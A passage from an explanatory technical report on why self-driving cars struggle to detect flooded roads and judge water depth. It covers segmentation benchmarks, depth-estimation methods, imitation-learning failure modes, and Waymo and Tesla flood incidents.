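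FRED has about 5,340 samples, each with images, a lidar scan and position data. At roughly ten samples a second, that is about nine minutes of driving, and neighbouring samples are nearly identical. For every front-camera image in the flooded runs, the team marked which pixels were water, road or anything else. A program carried the labels from frame to frame, and people then corrected them. The team didn't label the lidar scans directly, because the laser returned no reliable points across most of the water. FRED has no depth labels, so researchers can use it to test whether software finds water but not whether it can judge the water's depth.

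To score a network, Malone and colleagues used intersection over union. If $P$ is the set of pixels that the network marks as water and $G$ the set that really are water,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Suppose a flood covers 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,000 pixels, half of them correctly. The overlap is 500 pixels and the combined area is 1,500, so the score is 33%. A perfect outline scores 100%. The team also gave 100% to an image without water if the network marked no pixels. Under the same formula, marking even one pixel in such an image gives a score of zero, so the average over a run depends on false positives as well as on the outline of the flood.

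They trained one network themselves, using only the Mount Cotton run. It was DeepLab V3, a common design for labelling pixels, with an added "reflection attention unit" that steers the network towards reflections. They compared it with existing networks, used without further training: V-Flood, made for video of urban floods; two versions of GA-Nav, made for off-road terrain; and a YOLOv8 model trained on pictures of water. The table gives the average scores in per cent.

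| Network | Mount Cotton | Cambogan | Dairy Creek | Holmview | Pullenvale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab V3 with reflection unit | 86.88 (training site) | 31.06 | 6.93 | 18.82 | 17.99 |
| V-Flood | 30.31 | 19.37 | 43.42 | 19.77 | 19.53 |
| GA-Nav, first version | 21.78 | 13.59 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 20.83 |
| GA-Nav, second version | 23.0 | 0.56 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 7.62 |
| YOLOv8 | 19.22 | 12.35 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 24.88 |

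The 86.88 shows only that the network could fit the images it had trained on. At the other four sites it scored between 6.93 and 31.06. The training site has puddles and most of the test sites have floods, so part of this drop may come from the change in the type of water rather than the change in location. Training on one short run also makes the test harsh, and data from more sites would probably help. V-Flood was not trained on any of the five sites and still had the best score at a site outside a model's training data, 43.42 at Dairy Creek, but it scored below 20 at three of the others.

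These networks worked from single camera images, with no lidar, radar or map. A commercial robotaxi's perception system combines its sensors and learns from far more driving, although how much of that driving includes floods is not public. The scores are evidence that flooded roads are hard to recognise from images and that success on one road carries over poorly to others, but they don't measure how often a Waymo would miss a flood.

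Two kinds of error stood out. First, in the Cambogan run, the DeepLab network missed most of the flooding from moderately far away, though it outlined it fairly well from close up. Malone and colleagues don't give the distances in metres, but they point out that a car must detect water early to have room to stop.

Reflection may contribute to this, but the size of the water in the image probably matters too. The camera on their car covers 31.9° vertically with 1,200 rows of pixels. Seen from 2 m up, a 10 m stretch of water fills about 66 of those rows if it begins 21 m away, and about 15 if it begins 49 m away. The lidar's beams are 0.7° apart, so they hit a flat road about 3 m apart near 21 m. Near 49 m they land about 15 m apart, and the whole stretch of water could lie between two beams. Robotaxis probably have finer sensors, which would help with the water's small size in the image and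 the gaps between beams, but not with reflection.

The other common error was to report water on dry road, mostly where a shadow or an uneven surface changed how the asphalt looked. Malone and colleagues warn that such false positives can cause phantom braking, in which the car brakes hard for no reason. If a developer lowers the confidence required to report water, the software will catch distant floods sooner, but it will also mistake more shadows for water.

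### Judging depth

A car that detects water but can't judge its depth has to treat a harmless puddle and a flooded underpass alike. Stopping for passable water can block traffic, as happened in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that water spouting from manholes had flooded two lanes when a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A bystander who filmed the car called its lane the shallowest. A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. It is not known whether the cars overestimated the depth, had no estimate, or were following a rule to stop for any flood. Stopping was the right choice in other places that day, since the water in part of the Mission District reportedly reached about 90 cm.

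No sensor on an ordinary car measures water depth from a distance. Murky water hides the bottom from cameras and lidar, and radar mostly bounces off the surface. A developer has to work out the depth from other things the car can measure or look up.

#### Mapped road height and the waterline

Robotaxi companies already make detailed maps of the roads they serve. If such a map includes the height of the road surface, the depth at any point $x$ is

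$$D(x) = z_{\text{water}} - z_{\text{road}}(x)$$

The map supplies $z_{\text{road}}$. To find $z_{\text{water}}$, the car looks for the line where the road disappears under the water and reads the road's height there from the map. Still water is level, so that height applies to the whole flood. On a road that falls by 4%, the water is 40 cm deep 10 m past its edge. That depth is the published still-water limit for a large passenger car, and the self-driving car can calculate it without seeing the bottom.

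In 2004, Rankin and colleagues used software to find the far bank of a pond and took the bank's average height as the height of the water. The software then used that height to replace the false distances produced by reflections. The researchers wanted to correct their robot's terrain map rather than find the pond's depth, which would also have required a map of the ground under the water. They had no such map, but FRED's dry runs would provide one for four of its sites.

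The method needs an accurate waterline. On a 4% slope, misplacing the edge by 1 m changes the estimated depth by 4 cm, and misplacing it by 5 m changes the estimate by 20 cm, enough to change the result of almost any rule with a fixed depth limit. The main difficulty is telling where wet asphalt ends and shallow water begins, especially at night in the rain. Camera resolution is a smaller problem, since at 49 m one row of pixels on the FRED camera corresponds to about half a metre of flat road, or 2 cm of depth. A lidar with beams 15 m apart on the road would be too coarse to find the edge by itself.

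The car also has to know its own position, and floods make some positioning methods less accurate. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods that recognise a place by comparing a camera image with stored ones. On dry roads, all eight found the right place every time, to within 10 m. On flooded roads, seven lost an average of 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy and the eighth lost 18. At Cambogan, the worst site, accuracy fell to between 61% and 90%. A 10 m error along a 4% slope again changes the depth estimate by 40 cm. Satellite positioning like the FRED car's avoids this problem when the signal is good, because it is accurate to a few centimetres.

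Moving water isn't level, either. Where an obstacle stops a current of 2 m/s, the water can pile up by about 20 cm, and passing cars make waves. The map also shows the road as it was when surveyed. Floods leave mud and gravel, which make the water shallower than calculated, or carry away the roadbed, which makes it deeper. If the calculation gives 20 cm of water but the current has removed half a metre of road, the waterline looks the same but the true depth is 70 cm.

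#### Objects of known size

People often judge a flood's depth by what sticks out of the water, and software can do the same. A car's wheel with its tyre is about 65 cm across, so if only the top half is visible, the water at that wheel is a little over 30 cm deep. A typical American kerb is about 15 cm high, so if water covers it, the water beside it is at least that deep. The FRED car's camera could in principle resolve such details at 49 m, where one row of pixels covers about 2 cm of an upright object.

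Reflections can make the depth estimate wrong. Still water mirrors the visible half of a half-submerged wheel, so the two halves together look like a complete wheel on a dry road. Software that measures the wheel's visible height would then report no water, unless it recognised the lower half as a reflection.

Depth estimates can also fail because of the object used as a reference. A parked car may be standing on higher ground than the middle of the lane, or it may be afloat, in which case its wheels show only how deep it sits in the water. Kerbs and sign posts vary in height. A moving car ahead gives a reading along its path, but the wave it pushes up in front of its wheels can distort that reading. On an empty road at night, there may be no visible object to use.

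#### Sensors that measure at the car

Some off-road cars measure the depth of the water around them. Land Rover's *Wade Sensing Controls*, a section of an owner's manual, describes sensors on the underside of the door mirrors that send ultrasound down to the water and time the echo. The depth is the height of the mirror minus the distance to the water's surface. Flat water reflects the signal like a mirror, which helps here because the sensor points straight down and the echo comes straight back.

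The system shows no depth below 15 cm and stops working when the car goes faster than 10 km/h or the slope is steeper than 10°. Another Land Rover manual gives the speed limit as 16 km/h. Both manuals warn that the system can't detect a rapid increase in depth in time to alert the driver. When a car drives down a 4% slope at 10 km/h, the water gets 11 cm deeper every second. Once the car floats, the mirrors rise with the surface, so the reading stays the same however deep the water becomes.

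A cheaper option would be a contact sensor, a switch in the bumper that closes when water reaches it. It reacts only after the car has entered the water, so a faster car would end up deeper before it stopped. With the same delay and braking as before, a car moving at 5 km/h travels about 1 m further, which adds 4 cm of depth on a 4% slope. At 25 mph it would travel up to 21 m and add up to 85 cm, although the drag of the water would stop it sooner.

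Ultrasonic sensors can also point forwards. Jaguar Land Rover (2016) demonstrated sensors that identified the surface five metres ahead. The research project also included slowing down automatically for standing water. A car can stop within five metres from about 17 km/h. The company didn't say that the sensors could measure depth.

These devices are therefore of little use to a car deciding at road speed whether to enter a flood. They could still help a car that has slowed to a crawl at the water's edge, or one that has misjudged the water and has to decide whether to reverse.

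#### Roadside gauges

A roadside gauge can send the car the water depth before it arrives, which avoids the problem of stopping distance. Bexar County, which includes San Antonio, has a network of these gauges. Its contractor Kimley-Horn describes units with two pressure transducers next to low-lying roads and bridges. Water pressure increases by about 1 kPa for every 10 cm of depth, so the reading converts directly into a level. According to the San Antonio Report (2026), roughly 170 locations were active in May 2026, and the rest were due for upgrades by 2028. The readings go to a public website.

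New York's FloodNet uses ultrasonic sensors on sign poles and walls. According to Eos, they are accurate to within 25 mm and take a reading every minute. NYU Tandon's *The street-corner sensors that track flooding in real time* reports that there are more than 250 of them and that their data arrives with a delay of a minute or two. Radar gauges can be even more accurate. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* describes one, and lists waves, floating debris and stray reflections as sources of error. Both types of sensor measure depth far more accurately than a car could estimate it from 49 m away.

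Gauges have an obvious weakness in coverage, because each one measures a single spot and a blocked drain can flood a street that has never flooded before. The sensor may also be higher or lower than the lane, so someone has to survey the difference. Readings go out of date quickly, too. The City of San Antonio's *Flood Awareness Week* lists the ten low-water crossings with the most rescues from 2015 to 2025, led by Old Seguin Road at Salado Creek with 46, and describes many of them as only inches deep when a storm begins. A car using a two-minute-old reading needs to allow for the rise since then. It also needs a plan for a gauge that stops reporting, since a storm can cut the power or the network.

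#### Current and washouts

Whether a car can cross safely depends on the speed of the water as well as its depth, according to the published limits, and a depth gauge doesn't measure speed. A camera could try to track ripples or floating branches, but optical flow, the usual technique for measuring motion in video, works badly on water. *Water Detection through Spatio-Temporal Invariant Descriptors* (Mettes, Tan and Veltkamp, 2015) explains that the technique assumes a matt surface, even lighting and simple sideways movement, and water has none of these. Radar measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, but calm-looking water returns little echo.

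None of these methods can detect a washed-out section of road before the car drives into it. The waterline, the half-submerged kerb and the gauge on its post all show the level of the water's surface, but the hole is underneath. The sensors on the mirrors would register the extra depth only after the wheels had dropped into the hole. Where the water is moving fast enough to wash away a road, a car can't rule out a hole by measuring the surface more precisely.

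## What driving data teach a policy about water

Even a car that could measure a flood's depth exactly would need a policy that makes it stop. A policy trained by imitation learns how to respond to water from recordings of drivers who came to similar-looking water, and most of those drivers kept going.

### Copying frequencies

In a common form of imitation learning, the policy gives each possible action a probability, and training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible:

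$$\max_\theta \; \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The formula is the imitation formula from the first section, with the mismatch measured as minus the logarithm of this probability. Each recorded decision adds one term, and all terms have equal weight. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) distinguishes the true cost of an action, which the learner may never observe, from the stand-in it minimises, such as how often it disagrees with the driver. When disagreements are counted this way, one at a puddle counts as much as one at a flooded underpass.

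Take 1,000 wet patches that look alike to the policy. At 999 of them the water is shallow and the driver crosses. One is deep, and the driver turns back. If $q$ is the probability of stopping, training maximises

$$999 \log(1-q) + \log q$$

which is highest at $q = 1/1000$. The policy therefore stops 0.1% of the time. Because it can't tell which patch is deep, its stops fall at random, and it drives into the deep one 999 times out of 1,000. If the car always takes the most probable action, it never stops at all. A policy that outputs a speed does no better. If the recorded speeds are 10 m/s at the shallow patches and zero at the deep one, minimising the squared error gives 9.99 m/s, and minimising the absolute error gives 10 m/s.

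The decision rule from the discussion of the recall gives a different answer. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the water is deep, the car should stop whenever entering deep water would cost more than 1,000 times as much as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes $5 of people's time, the threshold is $5,000, much less than the price of a car. The threshold is higher on a fast road, where a needless stop costs more.

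### Adding a depth cue or a cost

Stopping at all 1,000 patches would avoid the flood but require 999 needless stops, too many for passengers to accept. The choice is easier if the policy can detect a cue to the depth, such as whether water covers the kerb. Suppose water covers the kerb at the deep patch and at four of the shallow ones. The policy then stops 20% of the time at these five patches and never at the other 995. Stopping at all five is right if driving into deep water is more than five times as bad as stopping needlessly, which it surely is. But the policy still copies how often drivers stopped, so if it takes the most probable action, it drives on at all five.

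A cost-sensitive objective changes that. The simplest version multiplies the term for the turned-back car by a weight $w$. The best $q$ is then $w/(999+w)$ without the cue and, with the cue, $w/(4+w)$ at the five patches.

| Policy | Chance of stopping at the deep patch | Expected needless stops at the 999 shallow patches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.1% | about 1 |
| Weight of 9,000, no cue | 90% | about 900 |
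| Kerb cue, no extra weight | 20% | about 1 |
| Kerb cue, weight of 36 | 90% | about 4 |

Weighting alone reduces one kind of error but increases the other. It works well only if the policy can also detect some difference between deep and shallow water.

A policy can't learn that difference from one car turning back, though. The scene might also contain a barricade, a fallen tree and a parked van, and a single example doesn't show which of them mattered. A million patches of water, 1,000 of them deep, give a policy that can perceive depth 1,000 examples from which to learn what deep water has in common. If the policy can't perceive depth, it still stops 0.1% of the time, whatever the depth.

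In *ChauffeurNet*, Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy to imitate 30 million driving examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving, and found that imitation alone wasn't enough. The car got stuck behind parked vehicles or hit them. The recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers expected the policy to learn only indirectly to avoid them, and to avoid them poorly in new situations. They added a penalty for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users, and altered some recorded paths so that training included collisions.

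A similar penalty for deep water would require training data that mark where the deep water is. ChauffeurNet's data did not. Its inputs were the road map, traffic lights, speed limits, the route, other road users and the car's own position and past motion. These inputs were the same for a flooded street as for a dry one unless other traffic behaved differently. Waymo's current system takes in sensor data, so it could at least learn from the water's appearance.

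### Rare events, unevenly spread

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 4,021 20-second segments for training and testing end-to-end models on hard cases. To measure how rare unusual situations are in Waymo's recordings, they searched 6.39 million miles of recent driving. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

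This 0.03% covers every kind of rare event in the dataset, from cyclists losing control to furniture on the road. The search criteria list "flooded road" as an example of an abnormal road condition, in a category that also includes animals and debris. Waymo was therefore looking for flooded roads in its recordings at least six months before the San Antonio flood. The paper doesn't give the number of flooded segments, and the cars on the road may not have learned from them. The FRED dataset from Brisbane has far more floodwater per minute, but it is only nine minutes long, which is far too short to train a policy.

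Collecting more ordinary driving data may not help. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes real driving as a few simple behaviours plus a long tail of complex reactions to rare events. As a dataset grows, it can gain examples of the common behaviours faster than it gains variety. In simulated towns, extra demonstrations helped less and less after a certain point, and performance in unfamiliar surroundings sometimes got worse.

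Xu and colleagues also moved away from pure imitation when scoring policies. The usual measure is the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. In WOD-E2E, trained raters instead judge three possible paths at a critical moment. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a safety fault, a late reaction or breaking the law, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. A model scores well if its path is close to a highly rated one. Across 19 submissions, this score and the distance measure were only loosely related, so a model can copy drivers closely and still choose a poor path.

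The scale is a poor guide to floods if a developer treats the standard deductions as penalties, because driving into deep water would then be only twice as bad as braking unnecessarily. That would put the threshold for stopping at 50%. Raters may deduct more for severe combinations of faults, which reduces the problem. But Poutine, the highest-scoring of the methods that Xu and colleagues describe in detail, has already used the score as its reward in reinforcement learning.

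Floods are also much more common in some cities than in others. In Tucson, many roads run through creek beds that are usually dry, and some streets double as storm drains. *Driving into Danger* (Coles and Hirschboeck, 2020) reports that hundreds of streets and intersections there may flood in intense rain, and that it rains eight to ten times a month in July and August. A policy trained mostly in a drier or better-drained city has a distribution gap in a place like Tucson, because flooded roads are more common there than in its training data.

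A difference in how often water is deep can reverse the right decision even if the water looks the same. If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, driving on is the better choice in a city where 1 in 10,000 wet patches is deep, but stopping is better by a factor of ten where 1 in 100 is deep. A policy copied from careful drivers in the first city would stop at only 1 in 10,000 patches in the second.

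When the April floods came, Waymo had been in San Antonio for about two months, with a service area of 60 square miles (155 km²), according to Texas Public Radio. It probably had little experience of flash floods there, but it also operated in Houston, Austin and Dallas and could have learned from floods in those cities. The public dataset doesn't show whether it did, because Xu and colleagues replaced the names of the cities with letters. Three cities supply most of the segments, and the others appear only in the test set.

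### Errors that build on each other

A policy's own mistakes can also take it into situations that the recordings don't cover. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in situations that the recorded drivers met. After the first mistake, it may be in a situation they never met and get every remaining step wrong. Ross and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can then reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$. With ten decisions a second for ten seconds, $T$ is 100. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 10,000, independent mistakes would average 0.01, but the bound for mistakes that build on each other is 1. This is a worst case, and a car that drifts slightly in its lane usually recovers.

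Drivers who turn back from a flood usually start braking well before the water's edge, so the recordings contain few moments in which a car is rolling slowly towards deep water from ten metres away. They contain many in which a car has slowed for shallow water and is about to cross it. A policy that brakes a little late could therefore end up close to the water and moving slowly, a situation in which nearly every recorded driver drove on.

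The car would then slow down for floodwater but still drive into it, as Waymo's recall report describes. However, Waymo hasn't said whether a learned policy made the decision in San Antonio.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy drives, an expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the policy is retrained on all the data collected so far. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to $T$ rather than its square. But the improvement depends on the expert being able to recover quickly from the policy's mistakes. Nobody can steer a floating car back onto the road, so one mistake in a flood may still be ruinous. Collecting the data on real roads would also mean letting the policy drive into floods. Ross and colleagues avoided the danger of real crashes by testing DAgger in a racing game and *Super Mario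 Bros.*

Bansal and colleagues found an easier way to train a policy to correct ordinary drift. They shifted the recorded car by up to half a metre, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and trained the policy on a smooth path back to the original route. The resulting examples include cars that have wandered out of their lane, but none that have come too close to deep water.

### Cues that go along with crossing

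A policy can also predict drivers' actions from the wrong evidence. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. When the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it can't trigger the braking.

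The car's own recent motion can also mislead a policy. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic video game that compared policies with and without access to the car's past positions. The policy with access predicted recorded driving better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other, though the results varied widely. Bansal and colleagues describe how a policy could learn to stop at a stop sign only when the car is already slowing down. To make their policy rely on the road scene, they hid the past motion in half of its training examples. A policy with this fault could continue into a flood because the car had been approaching it at a steady speed.

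Other misleading cues come from the scene. If most of the recorded drivers who turned back did so at a barricade or a police car, the policy may learn to stop for those rather than for the water. It would then perform well in tests on closed roads but fail in the first half-hour of a flash flood, before anyone has closed the road. If most of the recorded crossings were in traffic, the policy may also learn to treat a moving car ahead as a sign that the water is safe.

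De Haan and colleagues address this by training a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by letting the policy drive and scoring the results. In their tests, this method asked the expert far fewer questions than DAgger did. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, still describes causal confusion as a standing hazard of imitation learning. It notes that each known case has needed its own fix or costly expert help, with no evidence that a fix for one case works for another.

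Asking the expert can expose the barricade problem, since a sensible driver will say that they would stop for deep water even without a barricade. It helps less with the car ahead, because the method is meant to find the true causes of the driver's action, and for many human drivers the car ahead is one of them.

### Why people drive into floodwater

In the Tucson survey, Coles and Hirschboeck mailed questionnaires to 1,000 randomly chosen residents in 2007 and analysed 168 replies. They defined a flooded road as one where the water hides the surface, and 61% of respondents had driven through one. Respondents rated each influence on their decision from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). The main reason for crossing was that another vehicle had made it through. Its average rating was only 1.44, but 76% gave it at least some influence. The sample was older, whiter and better educated than the city, and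 people who answer a survey about floods may not be typical drivers.

For *Motorist behaviour during the 2015 Shoalhaven floods*, Gissing, Haynes and colleagues watched a flooded road in New South Wales, Australia, for nearly two hours one afternoon. Slow-moving water, an estimated 10 to 30 cm deep, covered about 50 m of the road, and barricades closed only one side. Of 154 motorists, 84% passed the "road closed" sign and drove through, including the driver of a school bus full of children. Some entered the water only after another vehicle had, and some turned back after another driver had done so.

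The largest of these studies is a national survey of 2,184 Australian adults, conducted in December 2018 and January 2019 (Fanham, 2020). *Flood risk communication* (Taylor, Tofa and Haynes, 2021) reports that 56% of respondents had driven through floodwater. The water was 30 cm deep or less in 70% of the incidents, and still or slow in 89%. Most of the trips were routine, and a fifth of these drivers were on their way home from work, according to Fanham. Many said they had considered the situation carefully first.

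About 91% of those who drove in reported no harm. The other 9% reported damage to the car or a need for rescue, which is a high rate. By the same decision rule, turning back is better if the average harm is more than about 11 times as bad as turning back. The survey also leaves out anyone who drowned. Shallow crossings were surely less risky than average and deep ones more, so the average can't show whether any single driver chose well.

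People's judgement of depth is not reliable either. Macquarie University's *Drivers risk death when driving into flood water* reports that 26% of residents surveyed after the 2017 floods in Western Australia thought it somewhat or completely safe to drive through knee-deep still water, which is above the published still-water limit for ordinary passenger cars. Stopping to look doesn't always help. In the survey behind *Why take the risk?*, 66.8% of participants said they would stop and assess the water, but 21% of that group intended to drive through regardless.

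Recordings of drivers who cross flooded roads would teach a policy to cross them too. Plain imitation also doesn't account for how the crossing ended. If a driver enters the water and stalls, the recording up to that moment still trains the policy to drive in, unless the developer removes it.

A policy that copies the average driver also copies people driving vehicles unlike its own. In Tucson, 77% of people with a truck or SUV had crossed a flooded road, compared with 51% of those with smaller vehicles. At the Shoalhaven site, four-wheel drives and SUVs made up 48% of the vehicles that went through. A robotaxi with 15 cm of ground clearance shouldn't copy a pickup, so a policy trained on a mixed fleet needs each recording labeled with the vehicle that made it.

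### Learning from the drivers who turn back

Large fleets also record drivers who avoid water. At the Shoalhaven site, 16% of motorists turned back, or about 25 cars in two hours on one minor road. In Tucson, 64% of respondents had at least once considered crossing a flooded road and decided against it. Most of them had crossed at another time, so the same drivers can provide examples of both decisions. If drivers cross at 10 cm and turn back at 50 cm, and the policy can detect the difference, it will learn a reasonable rule by imitation without anyone writing it down.

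But recordings of flooded roads miss much of the avoidance, because people who stay at home or take another road never appear in them. *Assessing motorist behavior during flash floods in Tucson, Arizona* (Coles and Walker, 2021) surveyed 108 people at 13 public places in the city. Of these, 88% said that if flooding was possible, they would do something to avoid it before leaving, such as changing their route or departure time.

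Suppose 100 drivers would normally use a road that floods, and 50 of them take another route. If the other 50 behave like the Shoalhaven motorists, 42 cross and 8 turn back. In recordings from that road, 84% of drivers cross, although only 42% of the original group did. The true bias could be larger or smaller, since stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour. More than half of Coles and Walker's respondents had at some point entered floodwater because they had no other route, didn't know of one or thought it was too far.

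The behaviour drivers see at the water's edge may be even more lopsided. Stevens, Taylor and Schismenos report in *Why do people try to drive through floodwater* that people in the Australian national survey who had driven through floodwater recalled about 64% of other vehicles driving through and only 2% turning round. These figures rely on memory, and people who crossed may be more likely to remember others who did.

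A developer can choose which drivers its policy learns from. It can search its recordings for cars that turned back, give them more weight in training, and drop crossings that ended badly. It can also use professional drivers who are told to stay out of water when they can't see the road beneath it. These choices make human driving much better training data, because someone has decided in advance which drivers were right about the water.

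## Whether driving models connect water with danger

A policy trained only on drivers who judged the water correctly could still learn to judge it by the wrong features. If the deep floods in the recordings were all wide and brown, and the shallow puddles were not, a policy that stops for wide brown water would make no mistakes in training. On the road, it would stop for a shallow puddle that is wide and brown, and drive into a narrow, clear pool 60 cm deep.

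A driving model represents the danger of water, rather than just its appearance, if some internal state varies with what the water would do to the car and the planned path depends on that state. The developer can look for such a state inside the network. Everyone else has to infer it from the car's behaviour, which four tests would help them do.

### Four tests

The depth test raises the water level in one place. The car should drive through 5 cm of water, and the depth at which it first stops should be below 40 cm, the published still-water limit for a large passenger car. But raising the water also makes it cover more of the road. In a dip with 4% slopes, water 5 cm deep at the lowest point is 2.5 m long, and water 60 cm deep is 30 m long. A model that stops for any large area of water, whatever its depth, would therefore pass. To detect such a model, the tester also needs a long, shallow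 sheet of water on a flat road and a short, deep pool in a steeper dip, such as one with 12% slopes, where water 60 cm deep is only 10 m long.

The transfer test uses floods unlike those in the training data, such as a burst water main on a sunny day or a flooded street with bollards and no kerbs. Networks can fail this test by not detecting the water, regardless of whether they connect water with danger. Malone and colleagues trained a network to outline water on a single road near Brisbane, and it did badly on four other roads. Outsiders can rarely run the test properly because they don't know which floods the developer trained on.

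The single-cue test changes one detail of a scene. If the tester removes the barricade but leaves the deep water, the self-driving car should still stop. If the waterline on a parked car rises from the hubcaps to the door handles, a self-driving car that would have driven on should now stop. Changing the colour of the reflected sky should not affect its decision.

The reasons test applies only to models that produce language. If the model writes that the road is flooded and the car must stop, the path it plans should have the car stop. Agreement by itself is weak evidence, because the text and the path may both follow from something else in the scene. A stronger version of the test is to edit the text and check whether the path changes.

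A car that refuses to drive through any water would do well on transfer and badly on depth. Waymo's cars came close to this in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, when several caused traffic jams because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On Oak Street, other drivers had to steer into deeper water to get round a stopped Waymo, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). On Fell Street, three support specialists spent half an hour moving another car to the right-hand lane. The cars were cautious about water, but on Oak Street at least, they don't seem to have adjusted their caution to its depth. This is a very loose test, because nobody has published the depths or the cars' logs.

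### The case for learned judgement

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, thinks that networks can learn judgements of this kind from driving data but that engineers can't write them down as rules. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a talk for a workshop at the ICCV computer vision conference, Elluswamy (2025) described Tesla's system as one end-to-end network that takes in video and outputs steering and acceleration. Tesla's earlier system handled perception and planning separately, which he said made it much easier to debug. The company abandoned that design partly because it couldn't put human preferences into code, such as when to brake for an obstacle, which depends on speed, comfort and the situation.

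A Tesla vice president gives the example of a clip in which a Tesla on a two-way road moves into the empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. A hand-written cost function normally penalises the oncoming lane heavily, so an engineer would have to weigh the "pain" of driving through a puddle against the risk of a head-on crash for every combination of puddle, visibility and traffic. He said the answer is obvious to a person looking at the scene. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which he calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that robots trained on human data learn "values that are aligned with what humans value".

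He also argued that the interface between perception and planning loses information, especially about uncertainty. This partly applies to floods. If a planner receives only the label "flooded lane", it can't respond differently to a 5% chance of deep water and a 60% chance. But a system with separate stages can also pass on probabilities. Waymo's model passes learned embeddings, which are long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, between its parts alongside the labelled objects.

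Tesla could also have many examples of floods to learn from, although it hasn't published how many. Its fleet does the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, and small programs on the cars pick out rare scenes to send back. Since 500 years is about 4.4 million hours, something that happens once in a million hours of driving would turn up about four times a day.

The claim about values is harder to accept for deep water. A driver who enters 50 cm of water has misjudged the depth or the danger, so a network trained on their driving learns that mistake rather than the driver's values. Tesla can leave such drivers out of the training data, and Elluswamy also mentioned reinforcement learning in a learned simulator. With either method, the judgement comes partly from whoever selects the data or writes the reward.

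#### What avoiding a puddle leaves open

Let $w$ be the cost the network in effect attaches to driving through the water, $o$ the cost of using the empty oncoming lane, and $s$ the cost of stopping or turning back. The Tesla in the clip went round the puddle, which is evidence that

$$w > o$$

To stop at a flood that covers both lanes, the network would need

$$w > s$$

If a driving model gives a penalty of 1 to going around water, 2 to driving through it and 20 to stopping, the car will go around every puddle it can but drive in when water covers the whole road. It will stop for a flood only if the penalty for driving through water rises steeply with depth, and one clip of one puddle can't show whether it does. People also avoid puddles for reasons unrelated to floating, such as potholes and splashing. A car that had learned only to avoid puddles might move to the other side of a flooded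 road, where the water could be deeper.

Another of Elluswamy's clips is better evidence of the kind of prediction that floods require. A car ahead spins on a highway, and the Tesla brakes at roughly 4 m/s² before that car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. Unlike a recording of a crash, however, a recording of a driver who turns back from a flood doesn't show the consequences of driving into the water.

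According to New India Abroad, Elluswamy has also said that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", and that the cameras already have enough information. This is partly right for flood depth, since a camera can see kerbs, parked cars and the waterline, but it can't see the bottom of a murky pool.

### Tesla's system near deep water

Two widely reported videos show a Tesla under software control encountering deep water. In one, from August 2023, a Model 3 was running FSD Beta, an earlier version of Tesla's driver-assistance software, at 60 mph (97 km/h) on a highway near Mono City, California. *Watch Tesla Model 3 Dive Into Flood Water* (Mihalascu, 2023) reports that the car passed a yellow "Flooded" sign and crossed a stream of water without slowing down. It hydroplaned, slid across the oncoming lane and ended up more than half under water in a pond. The driver, who was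 responsible for taking over, didn't intervene.

*Tesla FSD Beta Fails to Detect Flooded Road* (2023), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, concludes that the system failed to recognise the hazard. The video of the incident doesn't establish that, because a car that detected the water but gave it no weight would also have kept going at 60 mph. The case also doesn't show how the software would respond to deep water across the lane, because the deep water was beside the road and the car slid into it.

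The February 2026 video is more relevant, because the car was running version 14.2.2.4 of the end-to-end system. *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ tried to drive owner into a lake* (Electrek, 2026) gives the owner's account, and *Wrong Kind of Boat* (Landymore) describes the footage. On a quiet road at night, the car turned right onto a boat ramp and accelerated towards the lake. One frame shows it moving at 7 mph (11 km/h). A car can stop in about 3 m from that speed, so it might still have stopped in time, but speeding up towards the lake is some evidence that it did not treat the water as dangerous. The water in the frame is calm and reflects a docked boat, so the network may not have detected the water at all.

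Two videos are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people seldom post videos of cars that stop at the water's edge. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a page of the Model S manual, lists rain, debris and construction zones among the conditions that can cause trouble. It doesn't include standing water, though it describes the list as only a fraction of the possible cases.

### How general knowledge could reach a Waymo's brakes

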